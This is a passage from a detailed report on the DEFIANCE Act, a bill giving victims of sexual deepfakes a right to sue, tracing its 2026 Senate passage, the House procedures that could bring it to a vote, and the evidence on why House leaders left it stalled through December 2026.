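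Before the vote, Durbin told the Senate, "We just might create a law," and added, "Stay tuned." He seemed aware that the bill would be harder to pass in the House.

### Johnson's answer to The Independent

Within days, Garcia asked why the House was taking so long in *AOC’s bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate*, an analysis for The Independent. It was early to ask, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act had waited more than two months between its Senate and House votes. But Garcia cautioned against taking the second bill's progress for granted because the 2024 bill had died in the House.

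Johnson told The Independent, "I'm certainly in favor of it." He added, "We've got to find the vote tally," and said that the issue "should be a big bipartisan concern."

Johnson's remark about the tally probably meant that he wanted to know how many House members would vote for the bill. Speakers normally check this, but support was unlikely to be a problem after the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act 409–2. He may instead have been asking how the Senate had voted, but there was no tally of that vote. Either way, he did not promise a House vote or suggest a date. He had been more definite about the TAKE IT DOWN Act in March 2025.

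Ocasio-Cortez told The Independent that she had spoken with Johnson and that the remaining work was "having those conversations to ensure that the legislation moves." Her account was encouraging because the Speaker has great influence over which bills reach the floor, but it also meant that he had not yet agreed to a vote.

Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said she supported the bill and had just had a sexually explicit Grok image taken down. She blamed the people who prompt the software, not the technology, which fits the bill's focus on individuals. "We need to be moving fast on this," she said. Garcia presented Mace as an unexpected ally, and Mace is politically far from Ocasio-Cortez. But the U.S. Congress record lists Mace as a cosponsor of H.R. 3562, so her comments are weak evidence about Republicans who had not signed on.

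Garcia also mentioned Musk's renewed support for Republicans, but gave no evidence that it had affected the bill.

The article wrongly describes the DEFIANCE Act as a ban on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. The bill creates only a right to sue, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act already bans publishing such images under federal law. A reader of the article might think the House was leaving them legal. The article also names Ocasio-Cortez instead of Durbin as the sponsor of the bill the Senate passed.

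It is also not rare for the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The legislative database Open States shows that in November 2025 the Senate discharged the Judiciary Committee from another bill and passed it this way. It also shows that the House held that bill at the desk, and did the same in December with a bill the committee had approved. Holding the DEFIANCE Act at the desk in January was therefore not in itself a sign of resistance.

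### The January 22 press conference

On January 22, Ocasio-Cortez and her Republican co-leader, Laurel Lee, held a press conference at the Capitol with reality television star Paris Hilton. Other cosponsors joined them, including Mace, Republican Anna Paulina Luna and Democrats Sarah McBride and Rashida Tlaib, according to Mollenkamp's *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill*. These members agree on little else. Axios' *Paris Hilton joins AOC in fight against AI porn* (2026) credited the outcry over Grok with reviving the push for legislation.

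Hilton urged the House to pass the bill. When she was 19, someone released a private video of her without her consent. "People called it a scandal. It wasn't. It was abuse," she said, according to TheWrap's *Paris Hilton Says Her 2004 Sex Tape Leak Mirrors Today’s AI Deepfake*. She said there were no laws to protect her then, and that more than 100,000 explicit AI images of her now existed. Francesca Mani, a 17-year-old from New Jersey, said she learned at 14 that she was the subject of deepfakes. School administrators told her nobody could be held accountable because no law applied. Mani praised the bill's financial damages as consequences that "hit where it hurts."

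The two House sponsors asked for slightly different things. Ocasio-Cortez urged Johnson to put the bill "on the floor for a vote as quickly as possible," according to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026). Lee hoped the House Judiciary Committee would consider it "here soon," with a floor vote to follow. The requests are compatible, because a committee vote can lead quickly to a floor vote, as it did for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But Lee's approach depended on a committee that had not voted on the DEFIANCE Act in this Congress or the last.

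Both sponsors said talks with House leaders were going well. Ocasio-Cortez called her conversations with Johnson "positive and encouraging," and Lee said she was "very optimistic." House Republican leaders did not respond to a reporter's request for comment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC to push House* (2026).

Ocasio-Cortez also told the newspaper that the first bill failed because it passed the Senate "at the end of 2024" and Congress ended while supporters were making "real breakthroughs." It actually passed in July, but her broader point still holds because this time the House had almost a year instead of five months.

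She said that the sponsors had dealt with concerns about the 2024 bill and were "OK on that front" with technology companies. Lee said that "extensive work" had resolved any First Amendment problems. News reports quote neither of them on what had changed. Lee also said that the bill was "not a cause of action against a tech company" and did not change Section 230. She was right about Section 230, but her claim about tech companies went further than the bill's text and contradicted what Durbin had told the Senate nine days earlier.

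### What seemed likely at the end of January

A House vote in 2026 was more likely than not. The Speaker had said he supported the bill, a Republican was helping to lead it, and no House member had announced a campaign against it. If the House had taken as long as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it would have voted around the end of March.

The DEFIANCE Act seemed less likely to move at that pace. In his office's *Speaker Johnson Commends House Passage of the Take It Down Act*, Johnson had called Melania Trump's leadership "instrumental" in passing the earlier law. Hilton could attract media attention, but House Republicans had much less reason to please her than to please the first lady. Neither Johnson nor the sponsors had given a date for a committee meeting or a floor vote, and the news coverage that had helped prompt the Senate to act was likely to fade once X restricted Grok.

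A cautious reader might have expected the House to vote by the summer, with a meaningful chance that the bill would stall again. The earliest useful sign would have been a Judiciary Committee vote on H.R. 3562 or the addition of S. 1837 to the House floor schedule.

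## How the House can bring a Senate-passed bill to a vote

The House could pass the DEFIANCE Act in an afternoon without waiting for a committee. The usual method, suspension of the rules, requires a two-thirds majority and a Speaker willing to schedule the vote. Other members can force a vote against the Speaker's wishes, but only on the House version of the bill, which the Senate would then also have to pass.

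### The two versions

S. 1837 is still held at the House desk. Its companion, H.R. 3562, went to the House Judiciary Committee on May 21, 2025, and the U.S. Congress record lists no later action.

A bill goes to the president only after both chambers have passed the same bill with identical text. If the House passes S. 1837 unchanged, the bill goes to the president. If the House makes any change, the Senate has to agree to it first. If the House passes H.R. 3562 instead, the Senate has to pass that bill too, even if its text matches what senators approved in January.

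The Senate could again act quickly by unanimous consent. But a single senator could object, as Lummis did in 2024, and overcoming an objection takes floor time that Senate leaders may not want to use. The House would avoid that risk by passing S. 1837 unchanged.

| Route | Who decides | Votes needed in the House | Shortest time | Can it reach S. 1837? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | Leaders of both parties, then every member present | No objection | Minutes | Yes |
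| Suspension of the rules | The Speaker | Two thirds of those voting | One afternoon | Yes |
| Special rule | The Rules Committee, which works with the Speaker | A majority for the rule, then a majority for the bill | Two days, or about a week if the Judiciary Committee votes first | Yes |
| Discharge petition | Any 218 members | 218 signatures, then majority votes | About two weeks after the last signature | No, only H.R. 3562 |
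| Attachment to a larger bill | The negotiators of that bill | Whatever the larger bill needs | Depends on the larger bill | Its text, but not the bill itself |

### Unanimous consent

As in the Senate, a member could ask the House to take up S. 1837 and pass it without a recorded vote.

This method is harder for an individual member to use in the House. Under a decades-old policy of Speakers, the presiding officer hears such a request only if the leaders of both parties and of the relevant committee have cleared it in advance. Johnson kept his predecessors' announced policies when this Congress began, according to the Congressional Record. Ocasio-Cortez therefore can't make the request on her own, as a senator can.

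Even with clearance, one objection stops the bill, and two members voted against the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Suspension of the rules is safer if leaders expect a few opponents.

### Suspension of the rules

Suspension of the rules, which the House used to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, suits the DEFIANCE Act best. A member moves to suspend the rules and pass the bill. The House debates the motion for 40 minutes and then votes once to do both.

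The motion sets aside any rule that would delay the bill. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, the House can pass a bill this way even if no committee has approved it, so it could pass either version without a Judiciary Committee vote. Members cannot offer floor amendments, which helps protect the Senate's wording. However, the member who makes the motion can include changes in it, and would have to leave them out to keep that wording.

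The Speaker decides which suspension motions the House will consider, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House of Representatives*. If he refuses to recognize a member who wants to make one, the member cannot appeal.

The Speaker can take these motions only on Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays. Earlier rules also allowed them on any of the last six days of a session, but the House did not restore that provision when it rewrote the rule in January 2025. A vote on a Thursday or Friday in December would therefore need an extra step. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* lists a special rule and unanimous consent as the two options.

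If a suspension vote fell short of two thirds, leaders could still bring the bill back under a special rule, and the House could pass it by a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House*. For a popular bill, the greater risk is that the Speaker never schedules a vote.

### Committee approval and a special rule

The slower, more traditional route begins in the Judiciary Committee. Its chairman would schedule a markup, a meeting to debate and amend H.R. 3562, and a majority of the committee would have to approve the bill. The chairman can prevent a vote by not scheduling one. Resistance from the minority seems unlikely because Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, is a cosponsor.

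The bill would then usually go to the Rules Committee, which writes special rules. A special rule sets the length of debate and determines which amendments, if any, members can offer. The Congressional Institute's *U.S. House of Representatives Floor Procedures Manual* (2025) describes the committee as "an arm of the Majority leadership," so this route also depends on the Speaker in practice. It works as follows:

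1. The Rules Committee holds a hearing and reports a special rule.
2. The House waits until the next day, unless two thirds of members agree to go ahead or the session is in its last three days. The House can also adopt another special rule that waives the wait.
3. Members debate the rule for an hour and adopt it by a simple majority.
4. The House debates the bill itself, usually for about an hour.
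5. An opponent can move to send the bill back to committee. If that fails, a simple majority passes the bill.

The Rules Committee can write a rule for a Senate bill at the desk without waiting for the Judiciary Committee. It did so early in this Congress for S. 5, the Laken Riley Act, an immigration bill. The House Rules Committee's *119th Congress* lists the hearing on S. 5 and a House bill. The House passed S. 5 two days after the Senate did, so the procedure can be very fast when leaders want a bill passed.

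A special rule needs fewer votes than suspension, but those votes usually have to come from the majority party. By custom, the majority votes for the rule and the minority votes against it, even when many minority members support the bill. Johnson could therefore need nearly every Republican to adopt a rule for a bill that most Democrats want to pass. Suspension is the better option unless more than a third of the House opposes the bill.

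The House sometimes votes down a rule. *How Donald Trump Stole Congress* (2025), a report by the House Rules Committee's Democratic staff, counts nine defeats between January 2023 and December 2025, six of them under Johnson. The last defeat before those was in 2002. The report is openly partisan, but it lists each defeated rule by number and date.

It also objects that 84% of the special rules in the first year of this Congress were "closed," meaning members could offer no floor amendments. A closed rule would help S. 1837, because any amendment the House adopted would send the bill back to the Senate.

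After a committee votes on the House version, the House can take up the Senate's bill instead, as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so the Senate need not vote again. There is also a shortcut in the House rules, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *109th Congress, 2nd Session* (2006 edition), that lets a committee that has approved a House bill direct a member to call up a Senate bill that is substantially the same. The shortcut applies only to bills that do not need the House's more elaborate amending procedure, which is mainly for bills that involve money. The DEFIANCE Act would probably qualify, but the Judiciary Committee would have to approve H.R. 3562 first.

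### A discharge petition

A discharge petition lets 218 members force a vote that the Speaker and the committee chairman do not want. Members cannot use one on S. 1837 while that bill is at the desk.

There are two kinds of petition. One takes a bill away from a committee that has had it for at least 30 legislative days. (A legislative day lasts from when the House convenes until it adjourns, so it is normally a day on which the House meets.) The other takes a *special rule* away from the Rules Committee after the rule has been there for seven legislative days. The bill named in that rule must have been approved by a committee or have spent 30 legislative days in one. S. 1837 has never been in a House committee, so it qualifies for neither kind of petition.

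While S. 1837 is held at the desk, the Speaker can bring it to the floor without waiting for a committee, but members cannot use a discharge petition to force a vote. If he had referred it to the Judiciary Committee in January, members could have petitioned to discharge it later in the year.

H.R. 3562 is well past the 30-day mark, so members could file either kind of petition for it. A petition on the bill itself is simpler and would bring up the bill as introduced. A petition on a special rule takes longer to start but lets supporters set the terms of debate. Such a petition also remains valid if the committee approves the bill in the meantime, while a petition on the bill itself becomes moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2019).

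Supporters cannot write a rule for the House to pass H.R. 3562 and then take up S. 1837, because a petition may cover only one bill. If the petition succeeded, the Senate would therefore have to vote again.

Once 218 members have signed, seven legislative days must pass before a signer can announce plans to offer the motion. The Speaker must then make time for it within two legislative days. Members have sometimes collected all 218 signatures in one day, so in theory the process could take about two weeks. It usually takes far longer, because the Clerk of the House publishes every signer's name and most majority-party members do not want to defy their leaders in public.

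House leaders can also try to block a petition after it reaches 218 signatures. The Rules Committee can propose a rule that kills the petition, and the House will vote on that rule. In 2025, Republican Anna Paulina Luna, now a cosponsor of H.R. 3562, led a petition to let new parents in the House vote by proxy. It reached 218 signatures, but the House tabled the proposal, or set it aside, according to the Democratic staff's list of petitions. A petition can also run out of time, since members cannot offer a discharge motion in the last six days of a session.

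Nobody appears to have filed a discharge petition for the DEFIANCE Act. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, gives callers a script that demands a House vote but does not mention a petition. It probably would if one were open for signatures. According to the page, Speaker Johnson's decision on a floor vote is the "only thing blocking" the bill. This is true of S. 1837, but 218 members could have forced a vote on H.R. 3562 without him.

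### The petition on the Epstein files

Successful discharge petitions used to be rare. The Democratic staff report found that eight had reached 218 signatures in 30 years, four of them in 2025. By November 11, 2026, eight had succeeded in this Congress, according to ABC News' *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026).

In 2025, Republican Thomas Massie led the best-known of these petitions, which sought to force a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender. It targeted a special rule that would replace the text of an older bill, H.R. 185, with that of the Epstein Files Transparency Act, H.R. 4405, probably because H.R. 4405 was too new to meet the 30-day requirement. Supporters of the DEFIANCE Act would not need this workaround, because H.R. 3562 is old enough.

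Only four Republicans signed the petition: Massie, Lauren Boebert, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Nancy Mace. Every Democrat also signed, which gave it enough signatures. House leaders then scheduled H.R. 4405 under suspension of the rules instead of waiting for the discharge motion. The House passed it 427 to 1 on November 18, 2025. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and Donald Trump signed it the next day, as The Fulcrum's *Congress Votes With Only One House or Senate Dissenter, 2025* (2025) reported.

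Only four Republicans signed the petition, but nearly all Republicans voted for the bill. Signatures are therefore a poor measure of a bill's popularity, since members who would gladly vote for a bill may still refuse to sign. But The Fulcrum points out that Trump opposed releasing the files while the petition was circulating and had changed his mind by the time of the vote. The petition forced the vote, but it probably does not explain the whole margin.

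The case also suggests that needing a second Senate vote is not a serious objection to a petition. The Senate acted on the Epstein bill within a day, even though it had not passed the bill before. It has already passed S. 1837, so it might well act as quickly on H.R. 3562.

The second Epstein petition is a more recent example of how long the process takes. It reached 218 signatures on November 11, 2026, and ABC News put the earliest possible floor action at December 2 or 3, three weeks later, partly because of the Thanksgiving recess. All 214 Democrats signed, along with four Republicans who were about to leave Congress: Massie, Mace, Ralph Norman and Brian Fitzpatrick. Mace and Fitzpatrick also cosponsor H.R. 3562. If they and all 214 Democrats had signed a DEFIANCE Act petition, it would have needed only two more Republicans.

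### Two procedures that do not help

The Consensus Calendar is for popular bills that are stuck in committee. A bill qualifies if it has 290 cosponsors and keeps them for 25 legislative days after its sponsor files a motion. H.R. 3562 never came close to qualifying. The House is also not required to consider such bills after September 30 of an election year, so this route had closed before the November election.

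Another procedure, Calendar Wednesday, lets a committee bring a bill it has approved to the floor without a special rule. It does not apply to bills still in committee or to Senate bills held at the desk, so neither version of the DEFIANCE Act is eligible.

### Attachment to a larger bill

Supporters of a smaller bill often try to add its text to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as one that funds the government, or to the defense authorization bill that Congress passes every year. The party leaders and committee members who negotiate the larger bill then decide whether to include the text.

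The main advantage of adding the DEFIANCE Act to a larger bill is that the act would not need its own floor vote in either chamber. A member who disliked it would have to vote against the whole package to stop it. The Senate would also vote on the text as part of the larger bill, so the House would not need to act on S. 1837 itself.

Attaching the bill to other legislation is risky because negotiators can remove a provision as easily as they add one. They removed the TAKE IT DOWN Act this way in December 2024. An unrelated provision also gives opponents a procedural argument, because House rules require amendments to be relevant to the bill. The Rules Committee can waive this requirement, but since January 2025 any member has been able to challenge the waiver and force a vote on whether to consider the special rule that contains it.

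Attaching the DEFIANCE Act to another bill works best when leaders in both parties support it and no important negotiator objects. Suspension of the rules would probably work as well in those conditions, and would be simpler. Attachment is more useful when the House has no time left for separate bills.

### Counting the votes

The House has 435 seats, but only 431 were filled on June 10, 2026, according to the Speaker's announcement in the Congressional Record's *Swearing In of the Honorable James Gallagher* (2026). The table is based on the assumptions that all 431 members vote and that all 214 Democrats who signed the second Epstein petition would support the DEFIANCE Act.

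| Step | Number needed | Republicans needed if all 214 Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the rules | 288 | 74 |
| Final passage by simple majority | 216 | 2 |
| Discharge petition | 218 | 4 |

Semblen's count of members of Congress in early December implies that the House had 433 members, assuming a full Senate. That would raise the first two thresholds by one each. The petition threshold stays at 218 however many seats are vacant, so forcing a vote by petition can take slightly more support than winning that vote.

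Some members are absent from each vote, which lowers the number needed for two thirds. When 411 members voted on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it needed 274 votes and got 409. With the same turnout, the DEFIANCE Act could lose 135 of those supporters and still pass.

The cosponsor list is shorter but split almost evenly between the parties. In February 2026 the U.S. Congress record listed 50 cosponsors of H.R. 3562, 26 Democrats and 24 Republicans. One of the Democrats, Eleanor Holmes Norton, represents the District of Columbia and cannot vote on final passage or sign a discharge petition. Excluding her and adding Ocasio-Cortez and Lee, who lead the bill but are not on that list, gives 26 voting Democrats and 25 voting Republicans. The total has since grown to nearly 60.

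The cosponsors are a small fraction of the 288 members whose votes suspension might require. But many members vote for bills they never cosponsored, so the list is better evidence of support in both parties than of how many votes the bill would get. It includes 25 Republicans, and a petition would need only four who were willing to defy their leaders.

### Signs that the bill is moving

Someone following the bill from outside Congress can check several public sources. They are not equally informative.

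- **The House floor schedule.** The Majority Leader's office arranges it. The clearest sign would be S. 1837 on the list of bills for suspension. The rules do not require advance notice of a suspension motion, though, so a bill can reach the floor without appearing on an earlier list.
- **A Judiciary Committee markup of H.R. 3562.** This would show that the chairman was willing to let the bill advance. It would not guarantee a floor vote.
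- **A Rules Committee hearing.** A special rule for S. 1837 would usually mean a vote within days. But the text matters more than the number, because the House sometimes empties a Senate bill and fills it with something else. The House Rules Committee's *Rules Committee Prints* show S. 1071 carrying the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026, and S. 1383 carrying the SAVE America Act, an elections bill.
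- **The Clerk's list of discharge petitions.** The number of Republican signatures is more informative than the total, since Democrats can supply most of the 218 themselves.
- **The text of a defense or funding bill.** Searching it for "intimate digital forgery," the DEFIANCE Act's own term, would show whether negotiators had included the bill under another name.
- **The official list of actions on S. 1837.** As long as the last entry is "Held at the desk," the House has not acted on it. If the Speaker referred the bill to a committee this late in the Congress, that would be a bad sign, because it would put another step between the bill and the floor.

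New cosponsors, press conferences and supportive remarks from leaders are weaker signs of a coming vote because they don't commit anyone to a date. Johnson expressed support for the bill in January, but that did not put it on the floor schedule.

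## What House leaders did with the bill from February to December 2026

House leaders took no known step to advance the DEFIANCE Act between February and December 2, 2026. In July, Speaker Mike Johnson and Judiciary Committee Chairman Jim Jordan both spoke well of it to reporters, but neither gave a date for a vote. Majority Leader Steve Scalise appears not to have commented on it publicly. The bill gained several more cosponsors and an endorsement from OpenAI, and in November Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to ask again for a vote.

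### No committee vote and no floor vote

The Judiciary Committee does not appear to have voted on H.R. 3562 or held a hearing on it. In July, Jordan acknowledged to Politico that no committee action was in the works, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). A congressional bill tracker still listed H.R. 3562 as "Introduced" in late August, a status that committee approval would have changed.

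The evidence that no hearing took place is slightly weaker, because a hearing does not always change a bill's listed status. The committee may also have discussed deepfakes at a hearing on a broader subject. But the sponsors spent the year asking for action and had good reason to publicize a hearing on their bill, and they did not mention one in any reported statement.

The House never voted on S. 1837, and there is no sign that leaders ever scheduled a vote. Leaders do sometimes schedule a vote and then cancel it, as Roll Call's *Wrapup* (2026) reports they did with a veterans measure in July. If they had done this with S. 1837, its supporters would probably have complained about the cancellation, but they complained only that no vote had taken place.

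### February to June

Supporters probably did not hold a second event at the Capitol in February, although one report suggests they did. Hoodline's *DC Power Players Turn Up Heat On DEFIANCE Act* (2026) placed Hilton, survivors and members of Congress in Washington on Monday, February 16, to demand a vote, but that day was a federal holiday, when Congress seldom meets. Hoodline labels the article AI-assisted, and the article describes only the January 22 press conference in any detail. It also cites a February 15 report by a Fox station in Atlanta, which may have been a late account of that press conference.

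The House did not vote on the bill in the spring, and neither Johnson nor Jordan is known to have explained why at the time. The sponsors are not known to have complained publicly until July. They had described their talks with House leaders as encouraging in January, so they may have thought private negotiation would work better than public complaint, though this is a guess based on the timing.

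Support for the bill grew modestly during these months, as H.R. 3562 gained several cosponsors and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, endorsed the bill. OpenAI was the first AI company to do so, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement of DEFIANCE Act*. The announcement mentions the bill's passage in the Senate and was online by July 1, so the endorsement came in the first half of 2026.

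OpenAI's endorsement made it harder to argue that the bill threatened the AI industry. The company presumably thought the risk of being sued under the bill was small, or worth taking to support a popular cause. Its support was also consistent with Ocasio-Cortez's statement in January that she had settled technology companies' concerns. But the endorsement is weak evidence of what the rest of the industry thought. xAI, an OpenAI competitor whose chatbot had caused the uproar, had more reason to worry about lawsuits.

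In late June, a group of Republicans with grievances unrelated to the DEFIANCE Act blocked most business on the House floor, as McCarthy and Hill reported in *Conservative rebellion keeps House floor frozen* (2026). The blockade lasted until July 14, according to Bullis's *Mike Johnson breaks through GOP blockade to reopen House floor* (2026).

### Graham's death and the question for Jordan

Senator Lindsey Graham, the bill's Republican lead in the Senate, died suddenly on July 11. Ocasio-Cortez praised him for winning bipartisan support for the bill and called him instrumental in its passage, as Cirrone reported for Fox News in *AOC offers rare praise to late Sen Graham* (2026).

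S. 1837 had already passed the Senate, so Graham's death did not change its status. But the bill lost a senior Republican who could have lobbied colleagues in the House. If the House passed H.R. 3562 instead, the Senate would have to vote again without him.

Ocasio-Cortez used the attention to press for action. In January, she had directed her request to Johnson and described their talks as positive. By July, she was publicly pointing to Jim Jordan, a Republican chairman. According to Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It*, she told The Independent that the bill had passed the Senate unanimously with Republican support, and that people should "ask Jim Jordan" why it had not advanced in the House.

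She was right that Jordan controlled whether the committee took up H.R. 3562. But her answer understated Johnson's responsibility, because he could have brought the Senate's bill to the floor at any time without Jordan's committee. She may have wanted to avoid criticizing the Speaker while she still hoped to persuade him.

### What Johnson, Jordan and Lee told reporters in July

Politico asked Republicans the question that month and published their answers in its Playbook newsletter on July 23. Raw Story, a left-leaning site, relayed Jordan's and Lee's answers, and Wheeler, who writes for the conservative Daily Wire, relayed Johnson's.

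| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson, Speaker | In favor; no date | In favor; unsure of the bill's status in committee |
| Scalise, majority leader | No known statement | No known statement |
| Jordan, Judiciary chairman | No known statement | "Very important piece of legislation"; "We're talking to Laurel about it"; no timeline |
| Laurel Lee, lead Republican sponsor | "Very optimistic" | "Growing concern" |

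The quotations are probably accurate, because the two outlets have opposite politics and both reproduce the same remarks from Politico's anonymous sources almost word for word. However, each on-the-record answer appears in only one outlet. Johnson's is the least certain because Wheeler paraphrases it and makes small mistakes elsewhere, such as writing that Donald Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act "earlier this year" when he signed it in May 2025.

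Johnson gave his answer on Tuesday, July 21, a week after the House floor reopened. If Wheeler's paraphrase is right, the answer was strange, because Jordan's committee had held H.R. 3562 for 14 months without acting on it, and Johnson had discussed the bill with Ocasio-Cortez in January. He may not have followed it since, which would suggest that it was a low priority for him, or he may have known its status and preferred not to discuss it. Either way, he spoke as if the committee had to act next.

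Jordan's answer was warm but committed him to nothing. He did not object to any part of the bill, ask for changes, or claim that the committee was too busy. "We're talking to Laurel about it" could mean that he and Lee were negotiating over the text, or only that she kept asking him for a markup. A chairman would naturally deal with the sponsor from his own party, so his mentioning Lee and not Ocasio-Cortez doesn't mean much.

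The two answers left nobody responsible for the next step. Johnson referred to the committee, and Jordan referred to conversations with Lee, who had no power to schedule a vote in committee or on the House floor.

Lee's answer is the most informative of the three because she had the least to gain from criticizing her own party's leaders. Six months after hoping for prompt committee action, she told a reporter that she was worried. Politico's anonymous sources attributed the delay to Republican reluctance to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory, and Lee was apparently responding to this when she said, "I do not think, on any level, that should be a barrier" to a vote. She did not confirm the sources' explanation, but she did not dismiss it either, though a loyal member of the majority might have.

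Scalise's silence is harder to interpret. He had publicly promised a quick vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but reporters may not have asked him about the DEFIANCE Act.

### The sponsors' choices after July

On July 30, Ocasio-Cortez said on The Majority Report, a left-wing talk show, that she would "really implore" Speaker Johnson and other Republicans to act, according to TheWrap's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*. She said about one in eight middle schoolers had experienced a deepfake attack or knew someone who had. Her tone was harsher than in January, but she credited Lee by name and said of Republicans that "on this issue, they are capable of being better."

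By then the sponsors' two main options were to keep asking Johnson and Jordan or to start a discharge petition for H.R. 3562. They appear to have kept asking. A petition started in late July would have had time to collect signatures in September and again after the election, and Lee could have been one of the few Republicans it needed.

There were reasonable arguments against a petition. It would have forced Lee and the other Republican cosponsors to defy their leaders in public, and it might have ended any talks between Jordan and Lee. These arguments seemed stronger in July, when the sponsors could still hope for an autumn vote, than they do in hindsight.

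The House then left for its August recess, and the campaign for the November elections followed. No House leader is known to have commented on the bill between late July and mid-November.

### Hilton's return on November 17

Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17, two weeks after the midterm elections. The House had begun its lame-duck session, the period before the next Congress starts in January. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) described the visit as an attempt to renew pressure on House members over the stalled bill.

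Ocasio-Cortez and Hilton spoke outside the building, where Williams photographed them for *Capitol Lens* (2026). Lee co-hosted the event, and her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said that other House members and advocates also attended. In July, Lee had voiced concern to a reporter; now she was helping to lead a public event aimed at her own party's leadership, although the request had not changed since January.

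Hilton reminded her audience that she had stood there ten months earlier and "asked Congress to do something about it." "The laws aren't protecting us," she said, and she asked people to imagine how powerless a young girl without her resources would feel. By then, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal penalties had been in force for 18 months and its removal rule for six. She presumably meant that these measures had not worked well enough.

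She also cited two striking figures, which Open Magazine's *Paris Hilton Urges US House To Pass Bill Against AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported:

- **More than 50 million people affected by sexually explicit deepfakes.** This is hard to assess without knowing who counts as affected. It could include people who were depicted, people who were threatened, or people who know a victim.
- **83 of the 156 women who had served in the current Congress depicted in such images online.** That is 53%. Hilton attributed it to research on women lawmakers and called it "shocking but hardly surprising."

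The second figure was the better argument for this audience, since it meant most of the women in Congress were potential plaintiffs. But S. 1837 would probably not apply to past conduct, so it would not help them, or Hilton, with images already made and shared. They could sue if someone made new images or shared the old ones again after the bill became law.

CNBC covered the campaign on November 18. Semblen, citing that report, says OpenAI considers the bill smart legislation and thinks the House should pass it. The coverage was useful publicity but did not add a new supporter, because OpenAI had endorsed the bill months earlier.

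Johnson is not known to have replied. Open Magazine's account, which draws on the CBS News report, mentions no response from him or his office. His office may have responded with little notice, but a promise of a vote would surely have received more attention, and nothing supporters published in the following days suggests he had made one.

### The campaign aimed at the Speaker

Fight for the Future was still pressing Johnson for a floor vote a week later. On its campaign page, the group called the remaining weeks "our last chance" before the House left in December and supporters had to "start all over."

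The campaign was right to target Johnson, but it did so indirectly. Although the heading on its page addresses House leadership, the page connects callers to their own lawmakers' offices. Most of those lawmakers cannot schedule a vote, but they can ask Johnson for one. A Speaker is more likely to listen to many requests from members of his own party than to calls from strangers, so the method would work best in Republican districts. However, the suggested script does not include a request that the representative raise the bill with Johnson.

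Few members had taken a public position that such calls could change. On December 2, Semblen listed eight members of Congress as supporters, five of them Republicans, none as opponents, and 525 as not on record. These figures greatly understate the bill's support, because Semblen counts only members' own words and news reports of them. A member who cosponsored the bill without talking about it would appear as not on record. The absence of opponents is more informative, because it shows that after the bill had spent almost eleven months in the House, nobody there had attracted notice by arguing against it.

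### The bill's status on December 2

The House was still passing other legislation. On Tuesday, December 1, it agreed to the Senate's changes to the Survivor Justice Tax Prevention Act, according to the Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives' *Roll Call 332* (2026). This was the House's 332nd roll call of the year, and none had been on S. 1837. The rules allow suspension motions on Tuesdays, so Johnson could have scheduled the DEFIANCE Act for the same afternoon.

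On December 2, the latest date for which its status is documented, S. 1837 was still held at the desk, and the House had not voted on it. It had been in the House for 323 days, about twice as long as the 2024 version spent there before it expired.

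## Explanations for the delay, weighed against the evidence

The best-supported explanation for the delay is that Republican leaders did not want to give Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a success before a possible presidential run in 2028. The evidence for it comes mainly from four unnamed people who were working on the bill, and no House leader has confirmed it. A shortage of floor time could explain a few weeks of the delay in the summer but not the rest of the year. The other explanations, which involve the bill's wording, the technology industry and competing legislation, are mostly conjecture.

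### Denying Ocasio-Cortez a success

On July 23, Politico reported that Republican leaders were "scuttling" the DEFIANCE Act to avoid "handing AOC a major legislative victory." Raw Story, which relayed the report, attributed the claim to four people working closely on the legislation. One said "everything is aligned for it to pass" except that the leaders "don't want her to have this." Another said the leaders were failing many victims "just to prevent one member of Congress" from passing a bill. Politico's reporter, Will Steakin, added that the bill "would look splashy on a potential 2028 presidential résumé."

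Republicans plausibly had a reason to deny Ocasio-Cortez a success. Axios' *AOC wrestles with left-wing Dems as 2028 decision looms* (2026) reported in April that she was weighing a run, and in July she told Politico that she was "not ruling out" one. Wheeler noted that a University of New Hampshire poll of the state's Democratic primary that month put her first with 22%, one point ahead of Pete Buttigieg. Dace Potas, a conservative columnist at USA Today, urged conservatives to treat her as "a serious threat." None of this is evidence that Johnson or Jordan acted on that motive.

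People working closely on a bill usually hear when a leader's staff objects to the text, so the four sources' claim that everything else was aligned deserves some weight. They would know less about why Johnson and Jordan had not acted, unless one of those men or an aide had told them, and their published remarks do not describe any such conversation.

They also presumably wanted the bill to pass, and a report like this one might embarrass the leaders into scheduling a vote. Their party affiliations are not public. Any who worked for Ocasio-Cortez would also have gained from the suggestion that Republicans feared her. Any who worked for Republicans were criticizing their own side, which would make them more credible.

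Ocasio-Cortez gave her own explanation a week later, on the July 30 episode of The Majority Report. TheWrap quotes her as saying that people on her team had been told, "This can't move because it has her name on it." This is the closest thing to direct evidence that anyone has offered, but it has two weaknesses:

- She was describing other bills. She said they had passed committee unanimously, and the Judiciary Committee has never voted on the DEFIANCE Act.
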